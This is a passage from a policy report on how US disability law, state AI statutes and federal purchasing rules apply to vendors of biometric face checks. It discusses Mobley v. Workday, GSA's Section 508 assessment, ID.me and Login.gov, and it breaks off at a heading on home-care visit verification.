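Much of the evidence for the delay concerned schools and universities with large amounts of teaching material to convert, especially in science and mathematics. It has little bearing on identity checks, because one fix to a vendor's app can serve every government that uses it, without each town having to hire staff. The department conceded that some disabled people would have to request accessible documents and wait for them. For someone locked out of a benefits application, such a wait may mean weeks without money.

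The delay doesn't suspend Title II itself. A blind applicant who cannot get through a county's face check can still sue under its general ban on discrimination, but has to argue what equal access requires instead of pointing to a specific WCAG rule.

The Department of Health and Human Services has a parallel rule for organisations that receive its money, such as hospitals, clinics and social service providers. It adopts the same standard and also covers services provided through contractors. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed compliance by a year as well, to 11 May 2027 for recipients with 15 or more employees and 10 May 2028 for the rest. Many public bodies fall under both rules. The original health rule also forbids recipients to exclude disabled people through kiosks, but sets no technical standard for them. The extension changes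 only the web and app dates, so the kiosk provision already applies to a hospital whose kiosks check patients in by face.

The National Association of Counties told the White House budget office that counties might struggle to make outside contractors meet WCAG, according to a summary by the Department of Health and Human Services. The association based this on only 18 survey responses, but it is plausible because a small county has little leverage over a national vendor. The association wanted counties with fewer than 10,000 people to be fully exempt.

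Both departments changed the dates before asking for comments, with the last comment period ending on 6 July 2026, so they may still revise the rules. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents small organisations' interests within the federal government, has listed the Justice Department's rule among those it most wants rescinded, withdrawn or modified.

### LabCorp's kiosks and the problem of the uninjured customer

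Businesses have no equivalent rule. The Department of Justice began work on one for both governments and businesses in 2010, split it into two projects in 2015 and withdrew several of its proposals in 2017. It later revived only the one for governments. Courts therefore apply Title III's general duties to devices case by case. The main duties are to communicate effectively with disabled customers and to make reasonable changes to how the business operates.

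The best-known kiosk case concerns LabCorp, a medical laboratory company that installed touchscreen check-in kiosks that blind patients could not use without help. Two blind patients and the American Council of the Blind sued LabCorp, not the kiosk maker. LabCorp answered that patients could check in with staff at the desk. The patients objected that they had to wait for someone to notice them and had lost the privacy and independence that sighted patients had. An organization that uses face checks and relies on a staffed counter as the fallback can expect the same objection.

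Title III gives private plaintiffs no damages, so the patients added a claim under California's Unruh Act, which provides at least $4,000 per violation. The trial court allowed two class actions, one for a nationwide court order and one for damages on behalf of blind Californians. LabCorp put the possible damages at up to about $500 million a year. It appealed, arguing that many class members had suffered no injury because some blind patients had never wanted to use a kiosk. The Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can certify a damages class that includes uninjured people. It heard argument in April 2025 but dismissed the case that June without deciding the question. Justice Kavanaugh dissented and would have ruled for LabCorp.

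The open question matters more for biometrics than it did for LabCorp. A touchscreen with no speech output fails every blind person in the same way, but a face check rejects only some people with a given condition. If it rejected 30% of customers with facial differences, 70% of a class defined by facial difference would have no injury. Lawyers could instead define the class as everyone the software rejected, but they would need the logs to find those people, and the vendor may own the logs.

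### Phone makers and the FCC

Section 255 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, requires manufacturers to design telecommunications equipment that disabled people can use, if they can do so without much difficulty or expense. The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010 extended accessibility requirements to internet calling, electronic messaging and video conferencing. Its standard is somewhat stricter, because a company must make its product accessible unless doing so would take more than reasonable effort or expense.

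These laws could plausibly reach the fingerprint reader or face unlock built into a phone, since a person who can't unlock a phone can't make ordinary calls on it. The Access Board's guidelines under Section 255 contain the same biometrics provision (403.1) as the 508 Standards, but they bind manufacturers only when the FCC adopts them. Most phones would pass anyway because they also accept a PIN. A face check inside a banking or benefits app is not a communications service and so seems to fall outside both laws. A vendor that checks identity by live video call is a closer case because the 2010 law covers video conferencing.

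Only the FCC can enforce these duties. A user who has a dispute with a company under the 2010 law first asks the commission's staff to help settle it. If they can't settle it within 30 days, the user can file a complaint, which the commission must resolve within 180 days. Congress allowed fines of up to $100,000 a day and $1 million in total for a continuing violation. The FCC's reports to Congress describe few disputes, most of them settled informally, and fines have been rare.

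That record is hard to interpret. Mainstream phones have become far more accessible since 2010, and the threat of enforcement may have helped. But Apple and Google also had commercial reasons to improve their products, and some users may not know that they can complain. The 2010 law also requires manufacturers to keep records of how they consulted disabled people and to certify each year that they keep these records. No federal disability law imposes these duties on a company that sells face checks to banks.

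### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Title I offers another way to hold a vendor liable, because it defines "employer" to include any agent of an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., 55 minutes after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability.

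Workday argued that a software vendor is not an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case continue in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that an agent can be liable when an employer gives it a traditional employer function, and that rejecting applicants is such a function whether a person or a program does it. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's tools took part in hiring decisions instead of mechanically applying each employer's criteria.

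Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Biometrics present a similar difficulty, since an employer may see only that an applicant failed and have no way to find out why.

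Lin also limited who counts as an agent. A spreadsheet company does not become an employer's agent when the employer uses its software to filter out older applicants, nor does an email provider when it delivers rejections. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the claim that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for anyone. She let the disparate impact claim proceed, which alleges that the tools disproportionately rejected certain groups. Under federal law, a plaintiff who wins only on disparate impact can get back pay and a court order, but not compensatory or punitive damages.

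One objection is that agency law requires the employer to control its agent, and employers can't see inside Workday's algorithms. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, answers that control does not require inspection, because employers can switch features off, audit the results, override individual decisions or cancel the contract. Chang proposes asking how much weight employers give the vendor's output. If recruiters almost always follow the vendor's recommendations, the vendor has in effect made the decision. A developer who only publishes a model for others to install has not accepted that role and would not be an agent.

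Whether a face check would qualify is uncertain. The vendor would argue that confirming someone's identity is unrelated to choosing whom to hire, and would compare its product to the email program. But employers have long checked the identity of new hires, and the ADA covers application procedures as well as hiring. The argument for agency is strongest if a failed check ends the application and nobody at the employer reviews it, and much weaker if the software only flags the failure and a recruiter then calls the applicant to resolve it.

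Federal support for such cases has weakened. The EEOC backed Mobley's theory in a 2024 brief, but in January 2025 it removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. That April, an executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies. Chang argues that the agency theory survives because it rests on the statutes' wording and ordinary agency law. Even so, applicants will probably have to bring these cases themselves.

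The case is ongoing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's employment law and another plaintiff's ADA claim, which alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as gaps for medical leave. On 10 November Workday asked her to refuse class actions that it said could include millions of applicants, and to break up an age-discrimination group that more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday contends that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from the nearly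 500 that had not.

The court has not ruled on those arguments, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. People who fail a face check would have an easier time on this point, because they know the software examined them.

The definitions in Titles II and III don't include the word "agent". Title II covers governments and their "instrumentalities", and in 2010 a federal appeals court held in *Edison v. Douberly* that even a private company running a Florida prison was not an instrumentality. A vendor that supplies one step in a benefits application is even less like a government. Title III applies to whoever owns, leases or operates a place open to the public, and a software supplier normally does none of these. The theory in *Mobley* therefore helps job applicants but not people applying for benefits or opening a bank account.

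### Colorado and California

Colorado came closest to a general law on AI developers, but it replaced its 2024 AI Act before the act took effect. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the old act's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and makes developers liable only for uses that they intended, marketed or agreed to by contract.

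Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, financial services, public benefits and several other matters. Developers must give deployers a description of the training data, instructions for use and a list of known limitations. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these requirements.

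The act probably would not cover most face checks. It excludes technology for fraud prevention, "including identity verification". It also excludes technology for sanctions compliance, including facial recognition if its sole purpose is to confirm who someone is. The fraud exclusion is ambiguous in a way that might help disabled applicants. It ends with the words "required under state or federal law", and if that phrase applies to everything before it, the act would still cover a face check that an employer adopted by choice.

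Even then the vendor's duty would be light, because it has to disclose only the limitations it knows about. A company that never tested its product on people with facial differences would have little to report. The act's most useful provision may be the one that voids contract clauses indemnifying a party for its own discriminatory use of such technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor within the act's scope and its customers could no longer shift liability for their own violations onto each other.

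It is also unclear when the act can be enforced. The AI company xAI has challenged Colorado's law in court, and LawFuel reports that a stay on enforcement extends to the new act. The stay lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI doesn't have to file that request until the state has finished writing its detailed rules.

California has tried to bind developers more directly. A 2024 bill, AB 1757, would have made companies liable for inaccessible websites they build for others, but it stalled in the state Senate. AB 1018, a broader bill on automated decisions, failed to reach a final vote in 2025.

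California has got further through employment law. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a company that medically screened job applicants could be directly liable as the employers' agent. A company that examines applicants' faces is in a fairly similar position. In the June 2026 order described by Maatman and colleagues, Lin relied on *Raines* to hold that Workday's liability did not depend on its customers' liability, and that the law could apply to what Workday did at its California headquarters even when the applicant lived elsewhere. Many technology companies are based in California, so the order could matter well beyond the state. Regulations from October 2025, which Chang quotes, also define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated system.

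### One applicant, three face checks

In a hypothetical case, a deaf-blind woman who reads her phone through a braille display applies for a job, a bank account and benefits from a state agency. All three applications use the same vendor's face check. The app gives its directions as moving pictures and spoken prompts, neither of which reaches the braille display. It times out on each attempt and locks her out after the third.

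The state agency is liable for the failure at the benefits office under Title II and, if the programme receives federal money, Section 504. The claimant can ask a court to order the agency to provide another way of proving her identity and to pay her lawyer. She may also get damages if officials knew about the barrier and did nothing. States can sometimes claim immunity from damages under the ADA, but they generally waive immunity from Section 504 claims by accepting federal funds. From 26 April 2027 she could also argue that prompts her braille display cannot read break the WCAG rule, which should be simpler to prove. She has no claim against the vendor under disability law. The agency can recover its costs from the vendor only if the contract promised an accessible product, although fraud law, as in *Bashin v. Conduent*, may offer another route.

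With the employer, she should first ask for an accommodation, such as showing her documents in person with an interpreter who signs into her hands. If the company has at least 15 employees and refuses without good reason, she can file a charge with the EEOC and then sue. This is the only one of the three cases where she might also sue the vendor, particularly if the failed check rejected her application automatically or if the vendor works from California.

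The bank is responsible under Title III, but she can get only a court order and legal fees unless state law provides more, as California's does. If the bank has a branch nearby, it will probably say that she can open the account there, much as LabCorp pointed to its front desk. She can reply that other customers open accounts from home in ten minutes. An online-only bank would have no branch to offer, but in some parts of the country it could argue that Title III doesn't apply to it, because several federal appeals courts require a link to a physical place.

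## Can government purchasing make vendors comply?

Section 508 places no duty on vendors, but an agency can write one into a contract. To sell face checks to the federal government, a company has to win a competition, sign terms and deliver something the agency will pay for, and the agency can insist on accessibility at each step. Agencies often ask for it, but half of them check the accessibility of no more than half of what vendors deliver.

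That finding comes from GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, an annual survey by the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing. The survey drew 212 responses, 60 from agencies and 152 from bureaus and offices within them. The 60 agencies estimated how often they take these steps when they buy technology:

| Step | At least 90% of the time | More than half the time | Half the time or less |
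|---|---|---|---|
| Consider accessibility in market research | 38% | 18% | 37% |
| Put accessibility requirements in the solicitation | 48% | 8% | 37% |
| Consider accessibility when evaluating bids | 42% | 8% | 43% |
| Include contract clauses that hold the vendor to it | 38% | 13% | 41% |
| Check what the vendor delivers | 30% | 13% | 50% |
| Raise defects with the vendor | 45% | 8% | 40% |

The remaining 7% are agencies that buy no technology.

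### From market research to repairs

Suppose an agency wants kiosks that check visitors in by face at its field offices. Its staff begin with market research. At this stage they can ask vendors for documents and demonstrations, and find out whether any kiosk has a keypad that blind people can use as well as a camera. If they ignore accessibility during this research, they may not discover that a kiosk lacks such a keypad until the agency has signed a contract.

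The agency then issues a solicitation, which tells vendors what it wants and how it will choose. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020) proposed that purchasing documents identify the applicable accessibility standards. The final rule followed in August 2021. According to GSA's *FAR Update Comparison*, it amended the purchasing rules on planning, market research, describing an agency's needs and buying commercial products. Agencies perform this step more reliably than any other, but fewer than half do it almost every time.

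If a solicitation for a biometric kiosk cites only the 508 Standards, the vendor can satisfy provision 403.1 by including a PIN pad. The agency can also ask for a liveness check that requires no movement, or for failure rates among people with particular conditions, if it can justify these as genuine needs. Vendors have the most reason to agree while they are still competing for the contract.

Vendors usually respond to an agency's accessibility requirements with a conformance report. Most use the VPAT, a template published by ITI, the trade association that opposed a second biometric on airport kiosks. The vendor marks each standard, line by line, as supported, partly supported, not supported or not applicable, and adds remarks. It can do this without an outside tester. Agencies told GSA that these reports "remain inconsistent or unreliable", which leaves the agencies to test the products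 themselves. GSA doesn't count how many reports were wrong, or distinguish vendors who mislead from those who misunderstand the standards.

Even an accurate accessibility report can omit what a buyer of biometrics most needs to know. The template follows the 508 Standards, so it has no entry for how many people fail to enrol, and a vendor could complete it truthfully for a product that rejects everyone with facial paralysis.

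GSA has built a trial version of a shared library of conformance reports, so that one agency can see what a vendor told another. GSA eventually aims to validate the reports too, but the first working version will only list and locate them. Without validation, the library may reveal inconsistencies between the reports a vendor gives different agencies, but not an error repeated in all of them.

When the bids arrive, the agency could have disabled people try each kiosk. But only 13% of agencies test hardware with disabled users before deploying it, and only 15% test software this way. Staffing is one likely reason. Of the 60 agencies, 35 have only a part-time Section 508 manager, who spends an average of about nine hours a week on the role, and eight have no manager. Only a fifth of agencies require purchasing staff to take extra accessibility training.

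The contract can then make the vendor's answers binding. GSA advises agencies to specify how they will test the product and to require the vendor to repair or replace anything that fails, at its own expense. Without such a clause, an agency that later finds its kiosks reject people who can't blink may have to pay for the change. A vendor that knowingly makes a false promise may also face fraud liability. A biometrics contract should also cover updates, because the vendor can change the liveness check or the threshold after the agency has accepted the product.

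Agencies often skip a full competition and order from a standing contract that sets terms for many future purchases. The government can award such a contract without deciding whether each product meets accessibility standards. The contract only has to identify the products that the vendor says comply and show where to find the details. The office that places an order must make sure the product complies, so a field office ordering six kiosks may have to assess their face check without a specialist's help.

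Acceptance is when the agency can refuse to pay, and it is the step that agencies most often neglect. Only 30% of agencies almost always check deliverables (GSA's summary gives the figure as "less than 30%"). Government Executive (2025) reported from the previous year's assessment that about half of agencies accepted deliverables without confirming that they were accessible. Only 30% have a standard process for testing hardware, though GSA has drafted a common set of tests. Some checks on a kiosk take a minute, such as feeling for the raised mark on the 5 key, but the agency needs people with drooping eyelids to test whether the camera works for them.

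If the agency finds a defect, it can demand a repair, withhold payment or decline to renew the contract. Although 45% of agencies almost always raise defects with vendors, that figure probably overstates how well agencies enforce the requirements, because those that seldom test will seldom have a defect to raise. About 70% of agencies set no deadline for repairs. Among those that do, 80 to 90% report usually meeting it. GSA concludes that the main obstacle is management rather than technical difficulty, but the agencies that set deadlines probably cared more about accessibility to begin with. The conclusion is also more plausible for a missing label, which a developer can add in an afternoon, than for software that misreads certain faces, which may need new training data and retesting.

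GSA also wants agencies to record accessibility in their evaluations of a contractor's past performance, which other agencies consult before they award new work. This could worry a company that depends on federal contracts, but it would matter much less to one that sells mostly to banks.

### When an agency may buy an inaccessible product

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, lets agencies depart from the 508 Standards in several situations. GSA's *FAR Update Adds Revised 508 Standards* lists six general exceptions in the Standards themselves. The FAR distinguishes "exceptions", which remove the duty to meet the Standards, from "exemptions", which only reduce it.

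The exception for national security systems matters more for biometrics than for most technology, because military and intelligence agencies use biometrics to control access. The exception covers systems for intelligence, cryptology, military command and weapons, but not routine administration. A fingerprint reader that guards an intelligence database would probably be exempt, but a face check for veterans claiming benefits would not, even if the agency called it a security measure.

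Another exception covers technology that a contractor acquires for its own in-house use while performing a contract. A company that sells identity checks as a service might argue that it owns the software and the agency buys only a yes-or-no answer. This argument is weak when members of the public have to operate the software, because the FAR applies to services as well as products, and an app on an applicant's phone is hard to describe as in-house use.

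An agency can claim an exemption for undue burden if meeting the standards would cause significant difficulty or expense, given the resources available to the programme. Such a claim will rarely succeed for 403.1 because a PIN pad costs little. Agencies can also claim an exemption for fundamental alteration if making a product accessible would change its nature. An agency might claim this for a high-security door, arguing that a door with a PIN is no longer a biometric door, but 403.1 already lets the agency add a different biometric instead of a PIN.

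The most important exemption lets agencies buy the product that best meets the standards when none on the market fully conforms. In the fiscal 2025 survey, agencies reported 979 of these "best meets" exemptions in force, compared with 45 for undue burden and 34 for fundamental alteration. Eight agencies accounted for all 979. About half of agencies don't track such exemptions, so the true number is probably higher.

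To justify a best-meets purchase, the agency must describe its market research, list the requirements that no product could meet and explain why its choice came closest. It compares products against the 508 Standards, so failure rates don't count. A face check that labels every button but rejects many people with facial differences may therefore count as a better match than one that has one unlabelled button and rejects almost nobody. The agency can avoid this by listing low failure rates among its own needs before it compares products.

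An agency that uses any of the three exemptions must still give disabled people another means of access, but about 67% of agencies told GSA that they don't create or maintain plans for this. Some may have granted no exemptions and so have nothing to plan for. At the others, if a kiosk rejects someone, that person's access depends on whether the staff at the counter know what to do.

### New purchasing rules and the AI memos

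In 2025 the White House ordered a rewrite of the FAR to simplify it and remove unnecessary rules that no statute requires. Agencies have been working from interim versions. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 39 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) dates the new Part 39, on technology, to the middle of that year. The accessibility rules in *FAR Overhaul* are nearly the same as those in the official code, *Subpart 39.2* (2026). The new text keeps the duty to buy conforming products, the exemptions and the paperwork. It drops the separate definition of undue burden but states its substance elsewhere. Part 39 now emphasises faster purchases of new and emerging technology and does not mention AI or biometrics.

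On 23 June 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, the government proposed the first four rules to make the rewrite permanent. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*, a law firm's survey of the proposals, lists several changes to Part 39, none of them about accessibility. A proposed change outside Part 39 may matter more. Purchasing officers would have to look for commercial products on existing government-wide contracts before turning to the open market or commissioning something new. More purchases would then go through standing contracts, where the vendor's own claim of compliance is enough until somebody places an order. The change could also lead to more best-meets exemptions, since agencies would have less room to commission an accessible product when the market offers none.

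Under the other change, any FAR section not required by statute would expire after four years unless the government renewed it. The core accessibility duty looks safe because a statute, Section 508, requires the council that writes the FAR to adopt the Access Board's standards. Procedural details could be more at risk of expiring. The public had until 23 July to comment, and *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* notes that the proposals give no date for final rules.

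Two White House memos from April 2025 also cover federal agencies' use of AI (M-25-21) and their purchases of it (M-25-22). M-25-21 imposes extra duties for "high-impact" AI, roughly systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it, monitor it afterwards and offer people a way to appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive these duties. A face check that decides whether someone can claim a benefit plausibly qualifies, but the agency might argue that a failed check only sends the applicant to another queue. These safeguards could catch failures that the 508 Standards miss, but they too bind the agency, which has to pass them on to the vendor by contract. They also set no limit on how often a system can fail for disabled users.

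### How much federal technology is known to conform?

GSA scores agencies from 0 to 5. For fiscal 2025 they averaged 3.44 on how they buy technology, which GSA rates as high, and 1.96 on whether their technology conforms to accessibility standards, which it rates as low. The conformance score doesn't measure the share of federal technology that is accessible. Some agencies scored zero because they lacked the resources to test anything, and others because nothing they tested fully conformed. GSA also warns in its *Findings* that agencies that test more widely tend to report lower conformance, so an agency can look better by testing less.

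The figures behind the score are more informative. Multiplying the share that agencies tested by the share of tested items that passed gives the share known to conform:

| Technology | Owned or operated | Tested in the past year | Of those, fully conforming | Known to conform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.76 million | 4% | 83% | 3.3% |
| Software | 47,000 | 5% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Public web pages | 1.68 million | 37% | 72% | 27% |

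For about 97% of their hardware and nearly 98% of their software, agencies either had no test from the past year or had found a fault. Most of the products without a recent test may be accessible. But the 83% pass rate for tested hardware can't be extended to the untested hardware, because agencies probably didn't choose what to test at random. They may have tested the newest models, or the ones whose vendors could help.

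All these figures are agencies' own reports and estimates, from only 24 agencies for hardware and 27 for software. The survey got no response from 43 other agencies. The hardware category includes kiosks and the software category includes mobile apps, but neither has a separate figure for biometrics, so the known share for face checks could be higher or lower than 3%.

GSA also compared agencies' purchasing scores with how well their tested technology conformed, and found no meaningful relationship. GSA's explanation is that demands achieve little unless agencies check and follow up, which fits the low rate of acceptance testing. But the comparison is a weak test of whether purchasing can change vendors. The conformance scores depend on how much each agency tests, and they include web pages and documents that agencies produce themselves, which better contracts would do little to improve.

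### What happens when someone reports a fault

If nobody tests a product before it goes into use, disabled users will be the ones to find its faults. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, tested what happens when users report a fault. Its auditors posed as members of the public and told 23 agencies about accessibility problems on their websites. Fourteen fixed the problem and nine did not, according to GAO's *Federal Accessibility*, published on 19 November 2026.

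*Agencies left website accessibility problems unfixed after GAO flagged them* (Will, 2026) adds details from GAO's full report. The auditors wrote to agencies between September 2025 and February 2026 and counted the results in May. The nine agencies that had not fixed the problem included the Social Security Administration and the departments of State and Transportation. Nineteen agencies never replied, so at least ten of the fourteen that fixed the problem did so without telling the person who had asked. GAO cautions that the results don't necessarily represent how a given agency handles all its feedback.

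Formal complaints are rare. In the fiscal 2025 survey, 15 agencies reported 136 complaints in the past year, 81 of them at a single agency. Will reports that GAO thinks the count understates the problem, partly because of broken links and poor data, and partly because federal employees may fear that complaining would hurt their careers.

GAO also examined three departments. Homeland Security, whose officers use face recognition at airports and borders, generally followed good practice in testing technology before use, but it had gaps for some types of product and trouble with teams that build tools outside the normal process. The Department of Agriculture's accessibility policy was 12 years old. Housing and Urban Development had lost accessibility staff in 2025 and had paused work on updating its purchasing forms and verifying test results. Its officials had no department-wide figures on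 what technology it was buying or how much of it was accessible, and thought it "very likely" that some had gone into use untested. GAO recommended that Agriculture finish a new policy and that Housing find affordable ways to fill the missing roles. Neither department agreed or disagreed.

The faults GAO reported were on websites, and more than a third of agencies had done nothing about them after at least three months. Website faults are easier to handle because an auditor can spot a missing label remotely and the agency's own staff can often add it. When someone reports that a face check rejected them, the agency has to reproduce the failure, work out whether the instructions, the capture or the matching caused it, and then persuade the vendor to change software that every other customer also uses.

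## What happened when US public services bought biometric identity checks?

In the three cases below, vendors and agencies changed their identity checks mainly because of worries about privacy and fraud. Some of the changes helped disabled people, but their complaints were rarely the cause.

### ID.me's face checks for benefits and tax accounts

During the pandemic, at least 25 state agencies paid a private company, ID.me, nearly $45 million to check the identity of people claiming unemployment and other benefits. Applicants photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software compared the two faces. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began buying the same checks for online tax accounts in June 2021. ID.me was then the only vendor certified to the level the IRS needed, according to GAO's *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025). By April 2025 the IRS had committed $234.7 million.

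The company told congressional investigators that 10 to 15% of users could not get through its automated face check. That figure, like the state spending, comes from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Release Evidence Facial Recognition Company ID.me Downplayed Excessive Wait* (2022). The IRS commissioner testified in 2022 that about 70% of people passed the agency's identity check, compared with about 40% under its old system of personal questions. The other 30% presumably included impostors and people who gave up, so that share is not a false rejection rate. Neither the company's figure nor the IRS's separates disabled users from the rest.

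The best evidence on disabled users is from Oommen and Sharma, whose blind participants had more trouble photographing their ID than taking a selfie. One lost access to a Social Security account, which relies on ID.me and Login.gov, because every photo of the ID failed an automated quality check. The software gave no explanation that a screen reader could read. Another had learned to steady the phone at elbow height and then run the photo through text-recognition software to check that it showed the right side of the card.

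ID.me's fallback was a video call with one of its employees. In April 2021, the average wait for a call was more than four hours in 14 of the 21 states where ID.me checked unemployment claims, and nearly ten hours in North Dakota. The company had stopped offering appointments because it thought they were "hindering efficiency". Some users waited for hours and then lost their place when their internet connection failed, according to the ACLU's *Three Key Problems with the Government's Use of a Flawed Facial Recognition*. In New Jersey, the average wait was six minutes. The House investigators thought it was shorter there because the state had also hired another company to check people in person.

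Most of the public criticism was about privacy. Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition* (2022) reports that ID.me's chief executive apologised in January 2022 for saying that the system only compared a selfie with the user's own document. But in a coalition letter the next month, the ACLU (2022) and other organisations warned that face checks might be inaccessible to people with some disabilities. They also saw no sign that agencies had properly assessed the effects on marginalised groups. Three senators complained to the Labor Secretary about long waits and secrecy over results, according to ABC Action News' *Florida DEO stands by controversial facial recognition technology to verify IDs*.

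The IRS announced in February 2022 that it would move away from face recognition. A day later, AARP reports, ID.me offered all its government clients the option of having a human agent verify people. The IRS added that option to its contract the same month and stayed with the company. In January 2026, Collins (2026) reported a new IRS agreement with ID.me, worth up to $1 billion and running to December 2030. Social Security placed a nine-month order for $23.6 million in March 2026, according to HigherGov (2026).

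Taxpayers can now choose a video call with an agent before attempting a selfie, and can ask for the call in American Sign Language, according to the IRS's *Accessibility and compatibility features for signing in and creating an account*. Those who can't verify online can phone the agency or visit an office. These options should help someone whose face the software rejects, but they may do less for a blind person, because the video option can still involve uploading documents.

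The IRS pays only for successful verifications, which gives ID.me some incentive to verify people. The incentive is probably weakest for people who need a long call with an employee, since they cost the company more to verify. GAO also found that the IRS had no measurable goals for the programme. ID.me's separate contract for reporting on fraud had a plan with performance standards and acceptable quality levels. The contract for verifying taxpayers had no such plan because that type of purchase did not require one, according to Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025).

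Neither the House investigators nor GAO set out to test whether disabled people could use ID.me, so it is unknown how many of them it has shut out.

### Login.gov adds a selfie

GSA launched Login.gov, the government's own sign-in service, in 2017. It now has more than 100 million accounts and serves 54 agencies and states, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025). GSA buys components from vendors and sells the combined service to other agencies. LexisNexis, for instance, checks whether an ID is genuine and whether a phone number belongs to the applicant. GSA also has a $194.5 million purchasing agreement with eight companies, chosen from 17 bidders. The agreement runs to March 2034 but doesn't oblige GSA to buy anything, according to Biometric Update's *GSA names 8 identity proofing companies for $194.5M in Login.gov contracts*.

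Login.gov lost customers because it did not originally match faces. The IRS decided in 2020 that the service fell short of the federal identity standard, which requires a biometric comparison or a check in person. In 2023 GSA's inspector general found that GSA had misled agencies about the shortfall. GSA then tested face matching and opened it to agencies as an option in October 2024, according to Government Executive's *GSA's Login to offer face recognition to customer agencies* (2024). The new check includes liveness detection. It is unclear how many people now have to take it. *Identity Verification* (Cruz Cain, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress in July 2026, still called Login.gov's process "non-biometric" but also said that the service now meets the higher standard.

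In the *Login.gov Accessibility Conformance Report (ACR)* (2025), GSA concedes that photographing or uploading an ID is "not usable for users without vision". GSA still marks Login.gov as fully supporting keyboard use, because that WCAG criterion excludes tasks that depend on the user's movement, such as taking a picture. GSA tested the process with two blind people and four people with cognitive disabilities. Those with cognitive disabilities could finish, but found it repetitive, confusing and too long. GSA did no testing with people who have limited manipulation, reach or strength. It marked those criteria "not evaluated", a label that the report's template allows only for the optional top level of WCAG.

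The tests also predate the selfie check. GSA first issued the report in March 2023, and its only listed revision, in February 2025, was made to comply with an executive order. Agencies had been able to use face matching for four months by then, but the report doesn't cover selfies or liveness checks. GSA was unusually frank in the report about the problems with the ID photo, but Oommen and Sharma's participants were still describing that obstacle in 2026.

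Newer fraud tools that Login.gov offers agencies could create another obstacle because they analyse how people touch and move their devices. Someone who has a tremor or uses a screen reader may handle a phone in unusual ways. GSA should test whether the tools wrongly flag such people as fraudsters, a possibility that Cruz Cain does not discuss in testimony.

The main fallback is the post office. In 2024 GSA planned to let people choose this route from the start at more than 18,000 branches (ExecutiveGov, 2024). They enter their details online, receive a barcode and take it to the counter with a state ID within 30 days. This avoids the camera, so it should help blind people and people with facial differences, provided they can complete the online form and travel to a branch.

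In-person identity checks have created barriers at Social Security. In early 2025 the agency stopped verifying people by phone for many services, so they had to do it online or at a field office, while it was also closing offices. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate that in 35 states more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office. After protests from disability advocates, legislators and AARP, the agency exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare. Blind people who reach an office may find a terminal without braille or raised buttons. One of Oommen and Sharma's participants had to bring a friend and say a Social Security number aloud. The screen had an option for blind users, but selecting it changed nothing.

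Nine of the 21 agencies that GAO surveyed in 2024 reported technical problems with Login.gov too, including high failure rates. By July 2026, GSA had still not agreed with them on dates for fixing these problems. IDEMIA, one of Login.gov's suppliers, promotes its accessibility as a selling point. It used feedback from a software-testing company to make its service comply with WCAG, according to Biometric Update's *GSA has Section 508 concerns, Idemia touts accessibility advantage for Login.gov*. The features it advertises for its ID app, such as screen-reader support and adjustable contrast, improve only the interface.

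Agencies will soon have less choice of identity provider. On 31 August 2026 the director of the White House budget office issued a memo, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026), that made Login.gov the default for public websites. The most heavily used services have a year to add it and the rest have two. Agencies must also use Login.gov to verify identity unless it doesn't meet a service's requirements. They may keep another provider for people whom Login.gov cannot fully serve, and the memo gives young people and Americans abroad as examples but never mentions disability. An agency could still use this exception to keep ID.me's video calls for blind users, and could cite GSA's own conformance report as evidence that they need an alternative.

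The memo also tells agencies to monitor outcomes and suggests pass rates and abandonment rates as measures, but it doesn't call for separate figures for disabled people. With most federal services on one system, a single update could remove a barrier for blind people across those services or lock them out of many at once.

### Electronic visit verification in home care

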